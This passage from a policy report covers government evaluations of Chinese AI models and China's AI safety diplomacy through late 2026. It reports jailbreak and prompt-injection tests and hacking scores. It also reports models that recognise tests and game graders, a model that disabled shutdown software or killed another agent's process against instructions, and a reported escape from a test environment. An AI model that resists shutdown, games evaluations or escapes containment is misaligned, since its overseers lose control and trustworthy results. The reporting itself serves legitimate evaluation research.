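The jailbreak test comes closer to measuring deliberate misuse. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. But DeepSeek's models were fairly weak at hacking. In December 2025 CAISI published their scores alongside those of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit publicly catalogued software flaws, and Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that Shanghai AI Laboratory also used.

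| Model | CVE-Bench (%) | Cybench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, open weights) | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but CAISI considered it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI reported no test of the model's safeguards.

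R1-0528 solved 35.5% of the puzzles in CAISI's test but 25% in the Shanghai test, where it had one run at each puzzle and at most 30 messages. Such limits may explain the difference, which is larger than many of the gaps between models in the table. Scores from different testers are therefore hard to compare, even on the same benchmark.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier relies on item response theory, a method from school testing. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. On its scale, the chance that a model solves a task is:

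chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

An extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI gave V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task of difficulty 800, V4 Pro would succeed 50% of the time and GPT-5.5 93% of the time. On a task of difficulty 1,200, V4 Pro would succeed 9% of the time and GPT-5.5 59% of the time. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

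The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varied widely across tests, which a single overall score does not show. V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, 3 points below GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. On difficult hacking puzzles, it scored 32%, compared with 71%, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from only some of the puzzles.

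On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models that were two months old. There are two good reasons to trust CAISI's comparison more. CAISI committed to its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, so V4 Pro was unlikely to have seen their questions in training.

UK AISI tested only hacking, and its results varied by test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model five months older. In a long simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even then. AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence because it used only a few such networks. A model may also stall in a long attack because it loses track of the plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

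A weaker model can still be attractive to an attacker if it is much cheaper to run. In AISI's figures, one long run at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro at advertised prices. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for every attempt with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help with a step that V4 Pro occasionally completes, but not with one it can never do.

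### GLM-5.2 and its safeguards

CAISI's study of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is the most useful of the five on safeguards. The model resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's 2025 models. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks that hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked. When an automated system kept refining its attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. Chinese models therefore do not always trail American ones by as much as they did in 2025.

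GLM-5.2 was more likely to refuse hacking requests when their purpose was openly malicious. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even with a public jailbreak. CAISI then gave it ten tasks without an openly malicious purpose, each requiring it to build a working exploit over as many as 300 messages, and it refused none of them.

These tasks are hard for any developer to handle, because security staff also build exploits to check whether a flaw is serious, and a model that refused all such work would be less useful to them. But the refusals in the first test offer little protection against an attacker who does not state a criminal purpose.

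GLM-5.2 also scored lower than American models on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits. It scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American testers published their first results on 23 July and updated them in August. For the first results, they presumably tested a hosted version, since the weights were not yet public. They ran only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking.

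One test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for steps such as reproducing a crash or gaining control over the program's memory. The last step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

The other test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network that AISI had used for V4 Pro. It has about 20 computers, and a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has ten attempts.

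| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3's 32% was all partial credit, since it never completed an exploit. GLM-5.2 did worse, scoring 24% and reaching step 11 of the simulated attack on average.

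K3's one complete attack is more worrying than its average results. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself when directed to and given initial access. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But that rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single success in ten attempts. The simulated network also had no defenders, and nothing happened when the model set off an alarm. On a well-run network, the first failed attempt might alert somebody.

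K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out attacks during the evaluation. The testers had switched off the closed American models' outer filters for the capability comparison, so the results do not show how often the public versions would have refused. The August report of K3's escape from a British test environment came from an American security firm, and Moonshot did not immediately comment (The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026)).

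Scores from UK AISI and CAISI suggest that K3, released in July 2026, was roughly three to five months behind the American frontier, though neither gave the gap in months. K3 beat GLM-5.2, which had roughly the hacking skill of a model from February, but scored lower on ExploitBench than GPT-5.5, a model from April. The estimate is uncertain because GLM-5.2's score changed from 21.4% to 24% between CAISI's two reports.

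The scores in the table are far apart despite a lag of only three to five months, because the best American models improved very quickly after February. AISI cautioned that the lag it had measured for earlier open models did not predict whether later ones would make the same jump. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, as a possible reason for the gap. If so, K3 may have copied the general skills of American models more easily than their hacking skills, which those models' filters are meant to hold back.

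The K3 assessment came out four days before the deadline for publishing the weights, so Moonshot could in principle have used it when deciding about the release. The weights were public by 7 August. Moonshot removed hacking data from the training of its next model, K3.1 Pro, but nothing shows that the assessment was the reason.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Independent evidence on biological and chemical weapons is much more limited. None of CAISI's five evaluations measured whether a Chinese model could help someone make such a weapon. Their general science questions test knowledge that any biology or chemistry student might need.

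CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance found something similar for Kimi-K2.5. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer would count against the model even though it might well mislead a would-be attacker.

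According to a Chinese summary on Huxiu, *Red Lines*, the June 2026 CNAS assessment of seven Chinese developers, reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, compared with a human average of 22.6%. CNAS treats this as a sign that the model could be used for both medicine and weapons. The result is a reasonable warning, particularly since R1 dates from January 2025 and later models have more scientific knowledge, but the test used only written questions. None of the independent results described here comes from a human uplift trial of a Chinese model, and none covers chemical weapons.

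The rest of the CNAS report goes beyond safety testing. CNAS estimates that Chinese models are three to twelve months behind American ones and considers them able to support intelligence analysis and military planning. Part of its evidence is that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 scored about 50 to 56% on benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Pro, within 5 to 10 points of leading American models. SWE-Bench Pro tests software engineering, so it is weak evidence of an ability to support military planning.

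CNAS also wants the US Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. CAISI took 22 days for GLM-5.2 and a week for preliminary results on K3. CNAS asks for tests of jailbreaking and hijacking, which testers could probably finish in three days with automated tools. A careful trial with people in a laboratory would take far longer.

### Models that recognise a test

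These results depend on models behaving in tests as they would in use. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model's awareness of being tested can undermine tests of capability as well as behaviour.

In June 2026 Neo Research, a small laboratory in Singapore, published a study of evaluation awareness in Chinese models. Its founders, Clement Neo and Miro Pluckebaum, adapted an Anthropic test that places a model in fictional scenarios that threaten its goals or continued operation (Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). For example, a model working as an office assistant might learn that the company plans to replace it. Testers then see whether it accepts the decision or tries to prevent it.

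The researchers could tell from a model's written reasoning whether it suspected it was being tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, wrote that its scenario was probably fictional. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in nearly 80% of cases, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in 60%, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 in 39% and V4 Pro in 17%. Neo Research found that this awareness had risen from almost none in Chinese models within a few months.

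Accounts of the study differ on what the percentages mean. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that K2.6 both recognised the test and adjusted its response in 60% of cases. AI Safety Speaker events' *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, an announcement of a talk by Clement Neo, mentions only that the model showed awareness in 60% of cases. The second account fits Neo Research's definition better, since the definition covers only recognition. A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so the 60% figure does not show what share of the results were false.

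The low figure for V4 Pro is also not especially reassuring. The researchers attributed it to weaker reasoning, which suggests that DeepSeek's later models will recognise more tests. And a model may recognise a test without writing this down, so counting what models write can miss some of their awareness. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code slightly differently when a task looked like a test. After they suppressed every detectable mention of testing in one model's reasoning, a difference of 7 percentage points in its behaviour remained. In a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the difference was 65.3 points.

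Test awareness also appears in capability benchmarks. The biology software company LatchBio reviewed 2,544 runs of Kimi K3 on the company's own benchmark and found that the model referred to the test setup in about 61% of them, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5 (*Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*). K3 spent much of its effort guessing what the grader would reward, sometimes when there was no grader. Such guessing could raise a model's score without making it better at real work.

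In the other foreign tests, a model's awareness of being tested mostly weakens the evidence that it is safe. GLM-5.2 may have refused openly malicious requests partly because they looked like a test. Its willingness to build exploits is harder to attribute to test awareness, since a model that behaved more safely under testing would have refused. The same applies to K3. However, a model may also misbehave more if it treats a scenario as fictional.

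An October 2026 test by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, is difficult to interpret for this reason. Fangcun ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through 34 evaluations using DeepSeek's public API. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere (AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026)).

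Concordia AI found a similar rate, 40%, for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 without guardrails. Fangcun warned that V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise the tests. The model may therefore resist shutdown less often in normal use, if it was acting out a role, or more often, if it behaved better because it was being tested. Even so, the fall to 2% shows that a clear instruction had a large effect under the same conditions. But an operator would have to think to give that instruction, and the model ignored an instruction in the memory test.

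American models have the same problem. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced test results for its own models and Anthropic's. The Next Web reports Clement Neo's view that Western laboratories have invested much more in research on this kind of risk, while Chinese laboratories have focused on capability.

### Objections and Chinese responses

A government that competes with China has a stake in the results of these tests. When CAISI published its first evaluation, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, and its instructions refer to the AI of "adversaries". A tester in that position could choose benchmarks that favour American companies.

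The published methods answer much of this objection for the 2026 evaluations. CAISI fixed its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance. It also reproduced some of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's published scores, so it is unlikely to have run their models badly. And it published results that reflect well on the Chinese models: V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack. Outsiders cannot check the private benchmarks, but they can run ExploitBench. When Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with its rivals in August, its figures for K3 and GLM-5.2 matched those of the British and American testers. Whether Z.ai copied the figures or measured them itself, it evidently did not dispute them.

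DeepSeek did not claim to have caught up either. According to The Next Web, Neo Research estimated that V4 Pro's hacking skills trailed those of Anthropic's Mythos by three to six months, which was consistent with DeepSeek's own assessment at launch. CAISI estimated a larger gap of eight months, but for capabilities overall. Some of AISI's hacking results support the smaller estimate, and others support the larger one.

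The Chinese journal 文化纵横 responded to the CNAS report in the introduction to its translation, which Huxiu carried. The journal says the report reflects confrontational thinking and uses security threats to lobby the American government to suppress China. It links American hostility to the fear that cheap Chinese models will break a monopoly over the world's technology. CNAS's purpose does matter when reading the report, which recommends action by the United States and its allies, but the introduction does not challenge any of the scores. Political interest can also push in either direction, because Lutnick wanted Chinese AI to look weak, whereas the case for new restrictions is stronger if Chinese AI looks dangerous.

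A more technical objection is that the American and Chinese models had different protections. When CAISI tested safeguards, it ran the American models with their companies' filters on and GLM-5.2's weights without added filters. It did not test Z.ai's online service, and acknowledged that the service might have given different results. The comparison is therefore unfair to Z.ai as a chatbot provider, but it is still valid for anyone deciding which model to download or worried about what an attacker could download.

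CAISI would need to include an American model with open weights to compare how well developers train their models to refuse. It included one, gpt-oss, in the 2025 evaluation, but its description of the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests names only closed American models. Some of the gap on biology questions may therefore come from filters rather than better training.

The American models were tested for capability without their filters. An ordinary customer would get less help from the public versions, so the table for K3 probably overstates how far ahead of K3 those versions are in practice. Testing without filters is still the right way to measure capability, since filters can fail. AISI adds that its own results probably underestimate open models slightly, because it did not spend time tuning its setup to suit them.

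The objection about political content is correct but applies only to the first two evaluations, since CAISI's later reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 contain no political measure. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In December it found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. These results may matter to a newspaper or a school choosing a model, but they are irrelevant to whether the model can help with a weapon or an attack. The September announcement combined censorship and security in one headline finding, so someone who read only that could easily mistake them for a single danger.

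## China's international commitments compared with duties at home

Since 2023, Chinese leaders have repeatedly told other governments that advanced AI could cause great harm and must stay under human control. Some of the documents they signed or proposed mention testing, but as of early December 2026, none legally required Chinese developers to test models for catastrophic risk.

### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

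On 1 November 2023, China, 27 other countries and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in England. They recognised that the most capable models could, deliberately or accidentally, cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They affirmed that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through safety testing.

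The declaration takes a clear position on testing but makes only a weak promise. The governments did not agree on which dangers to test for, when to test, or what result should stop a release. The declaration is also a political statement, so it does not legally bind companies. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and AI companies went further and supported a role for governments in testing new models before release. That group included the United States, Britain and the EU, but not China.

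Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi Jinping announced China's own proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, China called for AI to remain under human control and for a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk, but did not specify the levels or the tests.

CnAISDA, the network of Chinese safety institutes, has represented China at international AI safety meetings since February 2025. Foreign safety institutes now know whom to invite, and the network's members that run tests can use what its delegates learn abroad. But CnAISDA has no authority over developers. If its delegates and UK AISI agreed on a good way to test whether models help users with pathogens, Alibaba could still ignore it.

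That month China also signed the Paris summit's general declaration, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Both governments were already testing frontier models, so a country's failure to sign is weak evidence about whether it tests them.

China did not join the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, and neither did the United States, Google or Meta. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Joining would have committed China to a little more on paper than Bletchley did, but a signatory could keep the testing promise without any outside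 testing by deciding that it was not appropriate.

A week later, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about a separate AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries. Mao replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles around it, according to Sina.

### Xi's speech and the World AI Cooperation Organization

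Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, his first time attending in person. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech contains Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi had raised loss of control at a Politburo study session in January, but as a risk of future technologies in general.

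Arcesati doubts that Xi meant exactly what Western safety researchers mean. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, used a broad idea of human control that included preserving human judgement and power. A government with that idea of control might respond by regulating how much people rely on chatbots, without checking whether a model resists being shut down.

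In the speech, Xi also called for new AI laws, technical systems for monitoring risk, an early warning system and emergency response mechanisms. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks the most likely immediate result is more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. But Xi also restated China's support for open-source AI, and a monitoring system could easily begin after release, when a model's weights are already on thousands of computers.

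That month, 29 countries agreed to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Chinese leaders had long promoted the idea, but AI Safety in China noted in late 2025 that details were still sparse. Schaefer sees the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology, and wants to see a broader range of members before calling it a success. None of the experts in the collection mentions a common test or a duty for developers. The organisation could still become useful for testing, because many countries that download Chinese models can't evaluate them alone and would benefit from a shared laboratory.

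### The dialogue with the United States

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the CAC and MIIT took part only as supporting agencies.

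That November, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a substantial result, but it concerned military use of AI and did not affect how companies test their models. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that a planned second round of the talks never reached the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025.

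Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected them within four to eight weeks. On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI as well as trade in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

The two governments announced an agreement at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The governments agreed to hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions testing. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese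 text still calls it AI.

It is also unclear what would count as an incident, since the White House did not define the word (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

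In prepared remarks on 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The remarks express one side's expectation and do not amount to an agreement.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). It said Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", among other subjects. The report did not mention testing models.

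The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account is consistent with a military agreement but does not mention one. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider safety deal, but neither Xinhua nor Bessent confirmed "minimum guardrails", and nobody has published their content.

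### What was in place by early December 2026

China and the United States had agreed to talk, to open an incident channel and, by Bessent's account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not announced a shared test, a red line for models or a definition of an incident. The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue that was due that month. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

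The table sets these undertakings beside the others.

| Undertaking | China's part | What it contains on testing | New legal duty for a Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Proposed it | A call for testing and assessment based on levels of risk | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Developers of powerful systems have a strong responsibility for safety, including through testing | None |
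| CnAISDA's work abroad, since February 2025 | Represented by the association | Discussion with foreign institutes; few signs of its own tests by June 2025 | None |
| Xi's speech, 17 July 2026 | Delivered by its leader | Calls for laws, risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Founder and host | No testing requirement reported | None |
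| China–US agreement, September 2026 | Agreed | Exchange of views on risks; incident channel; no test specified | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Did not sign | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November 2026 | Took part | None reported | None |

The table omits the Seoul pledges of May 2024 because companies rather than governments made them. Z.ai promised more about red lines in those pledges than the Chinese government has promised in any of these documents.

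### What the two sides could discuss

Participants and their advisers have suggested three subjects related to testing, the first of which is shared test methods. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposes technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises in which officials rehearse a crisis, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a review of Chinese commentary from May 2026.

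Agreeing on how to test models would be useful even if neither government showed the other a model. CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory got quite different scores for the same DeepSeek model on the same hacking puzzles. If the testers agreed on how many attempts and how much time a model gets, each government could at least interpret the other's results. Agreeing on biology tests would be harder, because a good test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon reveals something about how to make one.

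Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports a mutual exchange of evaluation methods, red-teaming and incident reports, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. That would presumably rule out an arrangement in which CAISI examines Chinese models and publishes the scores. China might accept one in which each side runs the same agreed test on its own models, though each would then have to trust the other's testers.

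The governments have made the most progress on incident notices. Xiao warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an agent on a Chinese company's servers escaped its test environment and damaged an American hospital's network, the Americans would see an attack coming from China, and a quick, believable warning could stop them from retaliating. But such a warning is a poor substitute for a test that would have found the problem before the model escaped. Nothing public indicates whether an event such as M4's attack on MiniMax's own systems would justify an alert, or whether the damage would first have to cross a border.

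Bessent's priority in May was the third subject, misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. He wanted a protocol to make sure such groups "don't get a hold of these models". Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, lists terrorist misuse and loss of control over AI agents among the risks the two countries could assess together.

Anyone, including terrorists, can download China's open-weight models, so Bessent's aim, taken literally, would require China to stop publishing the weights of its strongest models. Xi restated China's support for open source shortly before the two sides resumed talks in September, and Cai warns against using security as an excuse to restrict open models. A narrower agreement for both countries to test open models for a few weapons-related capabilities before release would fit both positions better, but neither government has publicly proposed one.

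### The case that diplomacy prepares domestic rules

On a hopeful reading of this record, China's leaders first endorse an idea internationally, officials then put it into national guidance, and binding rules follow later. TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework is good evidence for this reading. The committee published the framework in September 2024 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, and the framework repeated the initiative's call for testing based on levels of risk.

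The events of 2026 also seem to fit. Xi spoke about loss of control in July, and two months later Framework 3.0 covered the subject in much more detail than earlier versions. The safety standards that the press reported in November could be the next step.

But TC260 had used some of the same wording before Xi's speech. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a principle in September 2025, ten months earlier. DigiChina's experts were struck by Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks, but version 2.0 had sorted AI risks using the same Chinese terms. Xi may well have adopted the language of officials and their technical advisers. The speech is also unlikely to have inspired most of version 3.0, since drafting a long technical document usually takes more than two months.

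The hopeful reading may still be right, because a leader who repeats a warning from technical guidance gives more authority to the officials who wrote it. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers a plausible reason for the change. Lu says decision-makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem when Chinese models were far behind, and have become more concerned as the models approach the frontier. If Lu is right, domestic attention should keep growing whether or not the diplomacy succeeds.

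The weakness of this reading is that the evidence so far consists mostly of statements. More than three years after the Bletchley Declaration, guidance and speeches mention testing frontier models for catastrophic harm, but neither the filing test nor any other binding requirement includes it.

### The case that it serves China's standing abroad

On a sceptical reading, China talks about catastrophic risk because other countries expect it of a great power, while its regulators continue to concentrate on content. A former Biden administration official's account in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* gives this some support. The official says Beijing at first received the American proposal for talks coldly, but changed course after realising that the world was looking to the two most powerful countries for leadership and that taking part had little downside.

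Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, says in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that Beijing used the earlier meetings mainly to gather information about the United States. Hart also says Beijing often sent diplomats without technical knowledge of AI. McGuire predicts in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety.

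China's diplomacy in 2026 has also brought it benefits unrelated to testing. The World AI Cooperation Organization gives it a leading role among developing countries, which Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, considers the main audience for Xi's speech. After the Shenzhen meeting, analysts told Reuters that Xi had strengthened China's international position through the year's three summits with Trump (AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026).

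The contrast with domestic law is the best evidence for the sceptics. In autumn 2025, while Xi was promoting the new organisation abroad, China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but the article created no new duties for developers. The filing standard that took effect that November still had no category for weapons or hacking.

Some of the other evidence is less convincing. Hart and the former Biden official describe talks from 2024 or earlier, which they saw from the American side. Sending diplomats to a first meeting is normal, particularly when the foreign ministry is in charge. TC260 discusses deceptive models and shutdown refusals in guidance that Sheehan and Singer think is meant mainly for readers in China, so it is unlikely to be an attempt to impress foreigners.

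A desire for status can also lead to real rules, because a government that wants credit for leadership on AI safety may eventually have to show other countries some test results. But the sceptical reading better explains China's record on testing up to December 2026, since China has accepted several invitations to discuss dangerous capabilities but has not yet required any company to measure them.

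The make-up of the Chinese delegation would be a useful sign of change. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action. The United States could send CAISI to discuss test methods, but in China the institutes that run such tests are separate from the regulator that can hold back a service. If staff from both attended regularly, what they learned about tests would be much more likely to affect a release.

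### The same gap in the United States

The gap between international promises and domestic duties also exists outside China. The United States also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which did not oblige American companies to test anything either. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already warned in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

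Government testing before release is formally voluntary in the United States. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In practice, the government has been stricter. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

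American companies therefore have a strong reason to cooperate with a test that no law requires. Outsiders can't easily judge how good the tests are, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. In China, the CAC has a clearer legal power to hold back a public chatbot, but there is no public case of the government delaying a model because of test results on weapons, hacking or loss of control.

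## The debate over making catastrophic-risk tests mandatory

Analysts have several explanations for why, as of early December 2026, China's government had not ordered any company to test its models for catastrophic risk. Some of the most recent evidence comes from *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of four short reports for the Asia Society. It relays conversations with company leaders, researchers and people close to regulators at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The table shows who made each claim.

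| Claim | Writer | Voices behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators mainly mean information control by "safety" | Alvin Wang Graylin | "Contacts close to" the regulators, unnamed and uncounted |
| Laboratories treat safety as a compliance task | Graylin | No number given |
| Chip restrictions leave less for safety testing | Graylin | "Several", unnamed |
| The government has not pressed laboratories to close their weights | Graylin | Laboratory leaders, unnamed and uncounted |
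| The world needs an international standard for safety evaluation | Graylin | "Multiple", unnamed and unprompted |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory has no evident power to demand models before release | Paul Triolo | Triolo's own reading of the public evidence |
| Beijing will prefer risk tiers to a ban on open models | Kristy Loke | Loke's own forecast |

Most of the collection's claims about motives therefore come from one writer's account of private conversations. That account deserves some weight where documents or later events support it, and less where the speakers had something to gain.

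### Priority for content control

Graylin reports that Chinese authorities still concentrate on information security and on whether AI output follows the state's content rules, and pay comparatively little attention to weapons. The filing standard supports this, since none of its 31 categories specifically covers weapons or hacking.

Triolo left the same conference with a more hopeful impression, and thinks *anquan* is beginning to include loss of control and national security risks after years of referring mostly to public safety and social stability. The two accounts are compatible, because Triolo mainly describes safety researchers and their institutes, while Graylin's contacts were close to the people who write the rules. Graylin also noticed that some safety institutions were becoming more interested in loss of control.

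Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to get little support in Beijing, and thinks proposals to stop criminals from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks have better prospects. In September, TC260 discussed loss of control at length in its new framework, which made that prediction look too pessimistic. But the framework is only guidance, so it does not refute the claim about Beijing's priorities.

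### Priority for growth

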